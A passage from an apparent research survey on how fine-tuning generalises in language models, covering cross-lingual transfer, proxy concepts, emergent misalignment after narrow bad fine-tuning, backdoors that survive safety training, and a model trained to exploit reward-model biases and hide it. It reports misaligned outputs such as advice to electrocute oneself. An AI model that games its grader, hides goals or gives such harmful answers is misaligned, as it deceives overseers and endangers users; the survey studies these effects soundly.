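The gains don't show that truthfulness training transfers between languages, because nobody trained the models to be truthful in one language. Better connections between languages may explain some of the gains, but LLaMA-3-8B improved more in English (8.3 points) than on average (5.9). The factual content of the training text may have helped directly. The three models come from different developers and are close in size, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of scale.

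### Political opinions and unwanted behaviour

Political opinions give cleaner evidence of transfer, because researchers can test them in languages that models already understand well. Weeber and colleagues asked 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice websites. Six models answered consistently enough to analyse, and their opinions differed little between languages.

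This alone doesn't show that a model shares opinions across languages, because it could hold five separate sets of opinions that happen to agree. Weeber and colleagues therefore used preference training to push two models to the left or the right, with statements taken only from English-language party manifestos. If the opinions were separate, only the English answers should have moved, but the answers in all five languages moved by almost the same amount. The exceptions were small, such as a significant difference between languages on the welfare state in the model pushed to the right.

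The two models were Phi-3.5, with about 3 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. They come from different developers and differ in much more than size, so comparing them can't establish whether opinions transfer better in larger models. All five languages are also common in training data. Weeber and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Choenni and colleagues, in which fine-tuning changed a model's cultural values by different amounts in different languages. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the languages, the subject or the models.

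The same transfer would also give Spanish users any political slant that the developer hadn't noticed in the English data. Other unwanted effects also cross languages. English-only refusal training made the 8B Llama reply in the wrong language to Czech and German questions. Suppressing the English refusal direction removed refusals in many languages at once, but this changed the model's activations directly, so it isn't evidence about training. The training experiments taught refusals, opinions and translation, so they don't show whether emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad examples lead to broadly harmful behaviour, would spread from English to Tajik as easily as a political opinion spreads from English to Spanish.

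## How ambiguous training examples select a concept

Trainers who want a model to refuse to help with weapons usually give it examples rather than a rule, such as a few thousand requests, each paired with a refusal. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, and the model learns one of them or a mixture. Nobody can tell which until the model gets a request on which the rules disagree.

### Proxies for one rule

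A proxy is a concept that fits the training examples but differs from the intended concept elsewhere. Suppose the intended concept is "a request for help making or using a weapon", and all the examples concern guns and bombs. "A request for help making a gun or a bomb" fits them, but it is a too-narrow proxy because it leaves out nerve gas. "Anything about violence" also fits them, but it is an abstract proxy, meaning one that is broader than the intended concept.

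| Request | Intended concept | Too-narrow proxy | Abstract proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a pipe bomb | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| How to make nerve gas | refuse | help | refuse |
| Why the Battle of the Somme was so deadly | help | help | refuse |
| How to bake bread | help | help | help |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the concepts, so adding more requests like the first and last, however many, would not help choose between them.

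Some proxies differ from the intended concept without being broader or narrower than it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. Training on a few well-behaved examples seemed to fix them almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When the lengths were evened out and the content was kept, the models could again be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

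### The smallest weights that fit

The simplest model of the choice is a linear readout, which outputs a weighted sum of feature strengths. It should output 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "help". Every training example activates a narrow feature (making a gun or a bomb) at strength 1 and a general feature (violence) at strength $g$. With weights $w_n$ and $w_g$, fitting the examples requires

$$w_n + g\,w_g = 1$$

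Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. The pair $(1, 0)$ uses only the narrow feature and $(0, 1/g)$ uses only the general one. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, picks a particular pair:

1. The weights start at zero. The error's gradient is proportional to the example's features, $(1, g)$, so every step adds some multiple of $(1, g)$.
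2. The weights therefore always have the form $(c,\ cg)$.
3. Training stops when $c + cg^2 = 1$, so $c = 1/(1+g^2)$.

This solution also has the smallest weights, measured by $w_n^2 + w_g^2$. Any other solution adds a component perpendicular to $(1, g)$, which makes the weights larger without changing the output on the training examples.

An input that activates only the general feature, such as the question about the Somme, then gets the response

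$$g \cdot cg = \frac{g^2}{1+g^2}$$

An input with only the narrow feature gets $1/(1+g^2)$.

| $g$ | General feature only | Narrow feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

After identical training, a model that refuses whenever the response exceeds 0.5 will answer the question about the Somme at $g = 0.5$ and refuse it at $g = 3$. So if making a model larger strengthens its general features relative to its narrow ones, a larger model will generalize more broadly from the same data.

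More varied examples have the same effect. Suppose the examples cover $k$ kinds of weapon, each with its own narrow feature. The general feature is present in every example, so its weight grows with $k$, and the response to the general feature alone becomes $kg^2/(1+kg^2)$. Nine kinds of weapon at $g = 1$ give 0.9, the same as one kind at $g = 3$.

The calculation assumes that the general feature points in the same direction in new inputs as in the training examples. If the cosine between the two directions is $\alpha$, the response shrinks to $\alpha g^2/(1+g^2)$. A cosine of 0.67 would cut the response from 0.9 to 0.6. Yang and colleagues derive the growth of this cosine, and their solution also relies on a penalty that keeps the readout's weights small.

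### What counts as feature strength

In the toy readout, a feature's strength is a number in the input, but it is harder to say what strength corresponds to in a real network. Marks and Tegmark use salience, meaning how much the data vary along a feature's direction. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity, how often it gives the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract and use it. They make a feature more available by amplifying it, and less available by applying nonlinear transformations to it that the network has to undo. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists seven definitions of a "simple" feature from earlier work and expects them mostly to agree in practice, though nobody has shown that they do in large language models.

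For fine-tuning, the closest match to the toy comes from treating the model's outputs as linear in small changes to its weights. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) gives the smallest weight change that fits the new examples under this approximation:

$$\Delta W^\star = J^{\dagger} Z$$

$Z$ is the gap between the desired outputs and the current ones, $J$ is how much each output changes with each weight, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest solution. With a single example and $J = (1, g)$, the formula gives the toy's weights. A feature's strength is then how much changing the weights affects the output through that feature, which may differ from how strongly the feature activates. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind for realistic datasets. The measure is how well a label lines up with the directions in which the network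 learns fastest.

Hermann and colleagues' theory for linear networks implies the toy model's result. For two equally predictive features with amplifications 1 and $g$, their formula gives a response of $g^2/(1+g^2)$ to an input with only the second feature. Yet they conclude that linear networks are unbiased with respect to availability. Their theoretical score measures whether rescaling a feature changes the pattern of predictions, ignoring the predictions' overall size. A linear network of this kind can produce only one pattern, so the score can't detect a bias.

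Their experiments also included examples on which the two features disagreed, since each feature matched the label at most 90% of the time. A linear model can learn from those disagreements, and in these experiments it was nearly unbiased. Networks with nonlinear units, however, could prefer a more available feature even when it was less predictive, and this bias increased with depth. An image classifier likewise favoured the colour of a large shape over the more predictive colour of a small one.

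Bigger networks tended to use whichever feature was more available, which in an image may be the background. This doesn't mean that they are biased towards general concepts. Increasing a network's size leads it to learn a more general concept only if it makes that concept the more available one.

### Whether fine-tuning prefers small changes

In the toy example, gradient descent finds the smallest solution because the weights start at zero. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so by analogy it should find the smallest change to them. That prediction holds only under the linear approximation and depends on the fine-tuning method. LoRA, a common method, trains two small matrices whose product is added to the existing weights. According to *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, LoRA's solution is smallest in terms of those two matrices and depends on their starting values, so it generally differs from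 that of full fine-tuning.

The result also depends on the optimiser. Adam, which most language-model developers use in some form, rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. In the toy model it would move both weights equally, so the response to the general feature alone would be $g/(1+g)$, or 0.75 at $g = 3$ instead of 0.9. The model would still generalise more broadly as $g$ rises, but the effect would be weaker.

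Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution in a real model, one that fitted the training data equally well but behaved better on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under five schedules for the learning rate (the size of each training step) and found no meaningful difference between the runs. This is consistent with the idea that training strongly favours one solution. But the runs may also have reached different solutions that all affect behaviour on unrelated questions, and changing the schedule is a fairly weak way to steer a model towards a different solution. In a separate analysis, activations on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards, so the features a model already has seem to affect where the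 training generalises.

Longer training can reverse the effect of model size. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compares Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The larger models predicted unseen text better early in fine-tuning but worse after too much of it, because they memorised more, and a memorised example is a very narrow proxy.

### Which feature models use when two fit

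The most direct test of feature choice comes from Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, on 20 tasks in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature predicted the label equally well. In one task, every sentence in one class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the other class had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two features. A score of 1 meant the model always followed the grammar, and −1 meant it always followed the surface feature.

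The researchers first checked, with unambiguous training data, whether the models could learn each feature alone. Most could, even after little pretraining. But when both features fitted the training data, the models pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, followed the grammatical feature with any regularity, and it still often chose the surface feature.

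In terms of the toy, more pretraining raised $g$. It isn't clear how much of the increase came from model size, because Warstadt and colleagues used smaller models for the smaller datasets. The preference also depended on the pair of features. Most models ignored sentence length even when it predicted the label perfectly, but readily used whether a sentence was in title case.

There is similar evidence from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) measures how many bits a probe needs to learn each feature from GPT-2. In its sentiment tasks, the probe needed between 0.19 and 5.64 times as many bits to learn the unwanted feature as to learn the intended one. The measurements leave out GPT-2 large because of hardware limits, so they don't show how these ratios change with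 model size.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison of sizes by testing the open models OLMo3-7B and OLMo3-32B at many points during pretraining, mostly with ambiguous examples in the prompt instead of training on them. In one test, the prompt contained arithmetic problems whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model could do the subtraction and answer 8, or continue the sequence and answer 4. The larger model did the subtraction more often.

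OLMo3-32B did not perform reliably on this kind of test. It scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. Similar swings appeared when the prompt contained obviously true and false claims and the test used surprising ones, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The swings also affected what the model learned from fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent pretraining data determine which kind dominates. If so, a model's size does not fix $g$, and two checkpoints of one model could generalize differently from the same examples.

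Paren's experiments show that scaling up can also fail to make a deep rule learnable. The rule was a parity, which is whether a hidden half of a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Longer strings make it harder to learn. In one setup, five easy features each matched the label 60% of the time and one hard parity always matched it. With 8,000 training examples, small transformers mostly failed to use the hard parity once its string reached 10 bits. A fresh supply of examples often made them worse. In another setup, a wider transformer with 30 times the data and twice the training steps did worse than the smaller one. Paren attributes this to slow optimisation, since transformers learned longer parities when the number of steps grew in proportion to the data. These are tiny networks trained from scratch, so the results are weak evidence about what pretrained models find easy.

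### When broader is better

The toy's response of 0.9 is correct only if the new input falls under the intended concept. Trainers who teach honesty with examples about geography and medicine want it to extend to law, and those who teach refusals in English want them to extend to Tajik. In these cases the intended concept is general, and trainers can't list every instance. Broad generalisation is harmful when the behaviour should stay limited, as with refusals that shouldn't extend to military history, or when the examples are bad, as in the narrow fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. Even when trainers want broad generalisation, the model's general feature may not match the human concept.

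Many tasks require a model to generalize broadly in some ways but not in others. A rule for refusing weapons requests should cover nerve gas as well as bombs, but not history questions about the Battle of the Somme. Training on varied harmful requests makes the model less likely to learn the too-narrow proxy. Training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones makes it less likely to learn the abstract proxy, and without them, adding variety to the harmful requests makes the abstract proxy more likely.

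A few such counterexamples can be enough, but the model learns from them slowly. Suppose 0.1% of the toy model's training examples contain only the general feature and have the label "help". The only perfect solution is now $(1, 0)$, which ignores the general feature. But at $g = 3$, gradient descent corrects the response to that feature about 11,000 times more slowly than it fits the ambiguous examples. If training stops early, the model still responds to the general feature.

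Warstadt and colleagues found a similar dependence on the share of counterexamples. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to relying on grammar when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training examples contradicted the surface feature. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched. Standard RoBERTa needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000 training examples on one task that required choosing between irregular past-tense verbs and title case.

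More data helps only if some of it distinguishes the candidate concepts. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats a learner as looking for the shortest description of its training labels, made up of a rule and a list of the rule's errors. Suppose a simple rule takes 20 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a complex rule takes 200 bits and is always right. Listing the simple rule's errors takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the complex rule gives the shorter description after about 384 examples. If both rules are always right, the simple one gives the shorter description however much data is added.

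This also limits remedies that reweight existing data. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes briefly training a small model to find the examples it learns slowly, then repeating or rephrasing those examples for the main model. This can help the main model learn a feature that matters only in those examples, but it doesn't help if every example fits both concepts.

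Safety training can be ambiguous when a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Examples without the trigger fit both "behave well" and "behave well unless the trigger appears". In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 models at five sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and applied the same safety training to each. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the backdoor. When they did not, the backdoor survived at four of the five sizes.

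## When narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly

Bad training examples, like good ones, can fit more than one rule. A few thousand answers containing insecure code fit the rule "write insecure code", but they also fit "harm the user without saying so", which applies far beyond programming. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can lead to broadly harmful behaviour, called emergent misalignment. This suggests that models sometimes learn something closer to the broader rule.

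### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) mention answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the eradication of humans.

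GPT-4o did not change in this way when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on secure code. When they kept the vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The code was nearly the same with and without this framing, so the misalignment seems to have depended on what the code implied about its writer's intentions.

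A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and is coherent enough not to be gibberish. Betley and colleagues found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions they picked afterwards for their interesting results, compared with 6% on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% is the fairer estimate of how broadly behaviour changed, though the 48 questions are not a sample of ordinary use.

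Fine-tuning on bad advice can have the same broad effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 requests in each of eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any area made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

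When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, it became about as misaligned. This suggests that fine-tuning on bad data does more than weaken a model's earlier safety training. They also trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and got the same kind of result. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer. If that is enough to produce broad misalignment, the model probably already represents something that the training only needs to strengthen.

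Training data that isn't harmful can also cause misalignment. Domingues and colleagues list studies that caused it by training models on aesthetic preferences, scatological answers, or facts that each look innocent but together imply a particular character. Betley and colleagues call the last of these "weird generalization".

### Why the broad rule may be easier to learn

In the linear readout described earlier, training adjusts the weight on every feature that the examples activate, and a strong general feature gets most of the adjustment. Emergent misalignment would follow if "this speaker is reckless" is a stronger feature than "this speaker gives bad advice about medicine". Work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues supports this. As Askin and colleagues summarise it, narrow harmful fine-tuning moves a model into general misalignment more easily than into bad behaviour confined to the training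 topic.

Nadaf tested whether the general feature exists before fine-tuning starts, using Qwen2.5-14B, an open chat model. The procedure was as follows:

1. Take a written answer and run the model on it twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless, and once after a prompt that describes the same speaker as careful.
2. Subtract one set of activations from the other. Since the answer is identical both times, the difference reflects who the model has been told is speaking.
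3. Do this for many answers on one topic and keep the four directions that account for most of the differences.
4. Repeat for other topics and compare the directions.

The directions for four topics, including code and sports, overlapped by 0.51, compared with an expected 0.0008 for random directions. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at every step. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, but removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning on bad data, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

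This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but it doesn't show that training preferred the general solution over an available narrow one. With the directions removed, the model didn't learn to give bad advice on the training topic either. Giving reckless medical advice may be one way of acting like a reckless speaker, in which case there was no separate narrow behaviour to learn. Nadaf didn't run the experiment that would settle this.

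The readout also predicts that more varied examples should strengthen the general feature. Nadaf kept the total amount of bad data fixed and spread it over four topics instead of one. The model's preference for misaligned answers rose by somewhat more than the separate topics could explain. The actual rate of misaligned answers was 26.9% for the mixture and averaged 15.4% for single topics, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A mixture of harmless data on the same four topics gave 1.0%, so variety alone doesn't cause misalignment.

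Zhang and colleagues found no narrower solution when they varied the learning rate. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activations in fairly similar directions on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions, as one would expect from a single general change.

### Personas in the model

To find the concept that fine-tuning had strengthened, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations, using pretraining text. They then picked the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions increased most after fine-tuning on bad data, and steered the model with each one. Ten of these features could make the original GPT-4o misaligned and also reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

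The most effective of the ten features activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Its activity alone separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining because it has to predict what such characters write. Training on bad car advice strengthens a malicious character because that makes the bad advice more likely, and the same character also gives harmful advice on other subjects, such as recommending bank robbery.

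Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for the text most closely tied to these features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

If this is right, emergent misalignment is a clear case of an abstract proxy, because the behaviour attaches to a type of character the trainers never mentioned rather than to a task. But "a general harmful direction" is too simple a description of what the models learn. Several of Wang and colleagues' ten features concern sarcasm and satire rather than malice. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did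 produce factual errors.

Domingues and colleagues found the same variety in behaviour. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, in eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They scored each behaviour from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible rate). Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

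### Misalignment and model size

Larger models might be more prone to emergent misalignment if they have stronger general features. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models and GPT-4o on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each model then completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after fine-tuning on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after fine-tuning on insecure code.

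A judge model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored in each of two runs with different random seeds. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34* | 2.29 |
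| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99* | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34* | 1.00 |
| Seven other models | 4–120 | no effect | no effect |

GPT-4o dropped by 2.38 points. Schreiber and Goldstein use an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for its size. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the drop was 0.67. The correlation was 0.90 when they fine-tuned on reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models they tried misaligned, including the small ones.

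The models differed in more than size. They came from four open families and OpenAI, some had been trained as assistants and others hadn't, and the learning rate varied from model to model. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its Base version have the same number of parameters, but their average drops were 3.74 and 1.82 points, a gap larger than the whole effect in Qwen3-235B.

The length of training may also matter. Schreiber and Goldstein trained every open model for about 40 steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8, and its misalignment appeared only after that. If larger models tend to learn the task sooner, a fixed number of steps continues training them for longer after they have learned it, and part of the size trend would be due to learning speed.

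Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and misalignment. Their table averages over all eight behaviours and the 13 datasets, using the scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 |
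| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 |

All the models got the same fine-tuning recipe, so the two pairs of models within a family come closest to a fair comparison of model size. Gemma-3 was about equally susceptible at 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen3 was slightly less susceptible at 32 billion than at 8 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study by Chua and colleagues that found the opposite for the same two Qwen3 models. After training on bad medical advice, about 42% of answers were misaligned at 32 billion parameters and 0–9% at 8 billion. The trend within a family therefore seems to depend on the dataset and the test.

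Other details matter more than size in this table. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method reaches only part of its unusual architecture. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points on ordinary capability tests, so some of its bad answers may come from reduced capability. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset.

Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects from fine-tuning on insecure code only above 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70 billion, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But there is little support for a smooth increase in misalignment with model size. Other datasets can misalign much smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave 40% misaligned answers while staying 99% coherent.

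### Doubts about the effect

Some striking results depend on superficial properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, about 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to undo the damage from risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the recovery depended on response length. The paper also found no link between the onset of misalignment and a sudden change in the fine-tuned weights, although earlier work had reported one. The models did become misaligned, but these results cast doubt on claims about how sudden or how easily reversible the change is.

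The security-course control, which is the best evidence that models respond to implied intentions, also failed to replicate in a smaller model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the insecure code and on the version with the educational framing. Models trained on the insecure code gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version gave 4.5–8.0%. At the first training step, Nadaf measured how much each dataset would push the model towards misaligned answers and found a small difference in the expected direction, but it never showed up in what the model wrote. Perhaps only larger models act on the difference in intent, or the effect is specific to GPT-4o's training.

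In experiments by Askin and colleagues, misalignment also spread easily to other topics but less easily to other tasks. They fine-tuned models on misaligned answers from one combination of topic (medicine, finance or sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarization) at a time. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring, for instance, would be more likely to tutor harmfully about sports than to write a harmful summary of a medical text. This is partly because a summary leaves little room for coherent harm, but if a model had simply become "evil", its behaviour would be expected to depend less on the task.

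In an artificial version of the experiment, misalignment also spread across topics much more for tasks the model had already learned to perform accurately than for tasks it performed poorly. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model does a well-learned task with the same internal computation for every topic, so changing it for one topic changes it for all. If this holds for real language models, misalignment might spread further in larger models because they have learned more tasks well. But the evidence comes from a small GPT-2 trained on made-up sequences, where "misaligned" is a label for one of two arbitrary answers.

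Haseeb and Tahir (2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*) tested whether different bad datasets change the same parts of a model. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how strongly each head pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated, we would expect about 0.001 such heads ($368 \times (5/368)^3$).

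Replacing the top five heads' outputs with the original model's reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers changed little. The role of the three shared heads is less certain. Haseeb and Tahir found that transplanting these heads' outputs between copies restored 59% to 119% of the original effect on average, so the heads are partly interchangeable. But this test used only nine prompts, with fixed answers that the medical copy had written. All three copies also started from the same model, so the result doesn't show that separately trained models would use corresponding heads.

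### A model with a hidden goal

Fine-tuning on insecure code gave GPT-4o a broad disposition that nobody had planned. Marks and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, deliberately trained a broad goal into a language model to see whether auditors could find it. They first taught the model about errors supposedly made by reward models, which predict human ratings during reinforcement learning. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors.

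*Diff Mining* (2026) describes 52 invented biases in reward models. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate, and penalise a particular Kotlin programming construct. After teaching the model to exploit the biases, the researchers trained it to hide what it was doing.

The model also exploited biases that it had never been trained to exploit. Separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, can't explain this, because training had rewarded no habits for those biases. A general rule, "do whatever reward models rate highly", can explain all the behaviours, because the model had learned what reward models supposedly rate highly.

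There is evidence of this rule inside the model, where researchers found features for reward-model biases. Suppressing such features made one of the behaviours less common, so they seem to help cause it. *Diff Mining* looks for the tokens whose scores fine-tuning changed most. It found "Kotlin" and "chocolate", but also "AI", the theme that connects the biases.

The experiment shows that a trained objective can attach to a concept as abstract as the preferences of the system that grades the model. This is worrying for safety training because the goal "do what the grader likes" fits nearly every example that a grader has rewarded. But Marks and colleagues deliberately gave the model this concept and then trained the model to act on it, so their experiment doesn't show how often a model would arrive at such a goal in ordinary training, or whether a larger model would do so more often.

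### Changing what the data imply

If a model learns from what bad examples imply about the speaker, then changing the implication should change what it learns. The security-course version does this by giving the assistant an innocent reason to write vulnerable code. Inoculation prompting, a method by Tan and colleagues, adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour expected, such as a request for code with security holes. Insecure code is then evidence that the assistant follows instructions, not that it is malicious. Developers leave the instruction out when they use the model.

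According to Schreiber and Goldstein, inoculation cut misaligned answers in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. But the behaviour remains in the model, and targeted prompts can bring much of it back. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues, which found that some remedies produce models that pass the standard tests but become misaligned when the context contains a trigger. One would expect this risk from inoculation, since it teaches the model that the bad behaviour is appropriate in some contexts. Nadaf found that an inoculating instruction weakened the push towards misalignment at the first training step, and that a scrambled instruction of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. That suggests the meaning of the instruction matters, but Nadaf didn't test the fully trained model.

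Other remedies leave the meaning of the data alone:

- **Stopping early.** Schreiber and Goldstein saved each open model several times during training. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they could pick a version that showed no significant misalignment and had learned at least 90% of the insecure-code task. This never worked for medical advice, where the misalignment appeared along with the task.
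- **Smaller training steps.** For GPT-4o, they cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.
- **Adding good examples afterwards.** Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5% with a similar amount of correct health advice. *An Emergent Mirage* is a reason to check whether response length plays a part in results like these.
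- **Checking the data.** When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, so monitoring it could give an early warning.

Intervening directly on the persona directions is riskier. Removing them during training prevented misalignment but also the narrow behaviour, which would be a problem if the developer wanted that behaviour. Nadaf also describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, possibly because the training compensated for the steering. Nadaf tried three times to edit the disposition out of the weights after training, and each attempt failed. In one, the edited model became misaligned again at the same steering strength as before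 the edit.

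## Concepts for which humans have no words

The hidden goal that Anthropic's researchers trained into a model, to do what reward models rate highly, was easy to put into words. A model might also rely on a superhuman concept, meaning one that improves its performance and that humans have not named or used. Board games are a good place to look for these concepts because some programs play better than any human and it is easy to tell who won.

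### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without training on human games. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each move and a value, an estimate of which side is winning. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. Together, the network and the search play all three games at a superhuman level.

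Language models learn from human writing, so it isn't surprising that they have human concepts. AlphaZero learned chess without human data, and *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) tested whether it had developed human chess concepts anyway. Conventional chess programs already contain formulas for many of these concepts, such as the mobility of the pieces or the existence of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop). The researchers used the formulas to label positions, then trained sparse linear probes to predict the labels from AlphaZero's activations in every block of the network and at many points during training.

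The probes recovered many of the concepts, often more accurately from the internal layers than from the raw board, which suggests that the network computes the relevant information. Many concepts appeared at about the same time early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing quickly. The researchers then tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimates from the human concepts. Early on, these estimates depended mainly on material, the total worth of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only much later.

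As with any probe, this shows correlation, not that AlphaZero uses the concepts. The predictions also tended to be incomplete. What the probes missed could be noise, human concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly, or something no chess player has a name for.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that human concepts become harder to detect in the deeper layers of another chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in deeper layers, which they describe as a drift towards "alien representations".

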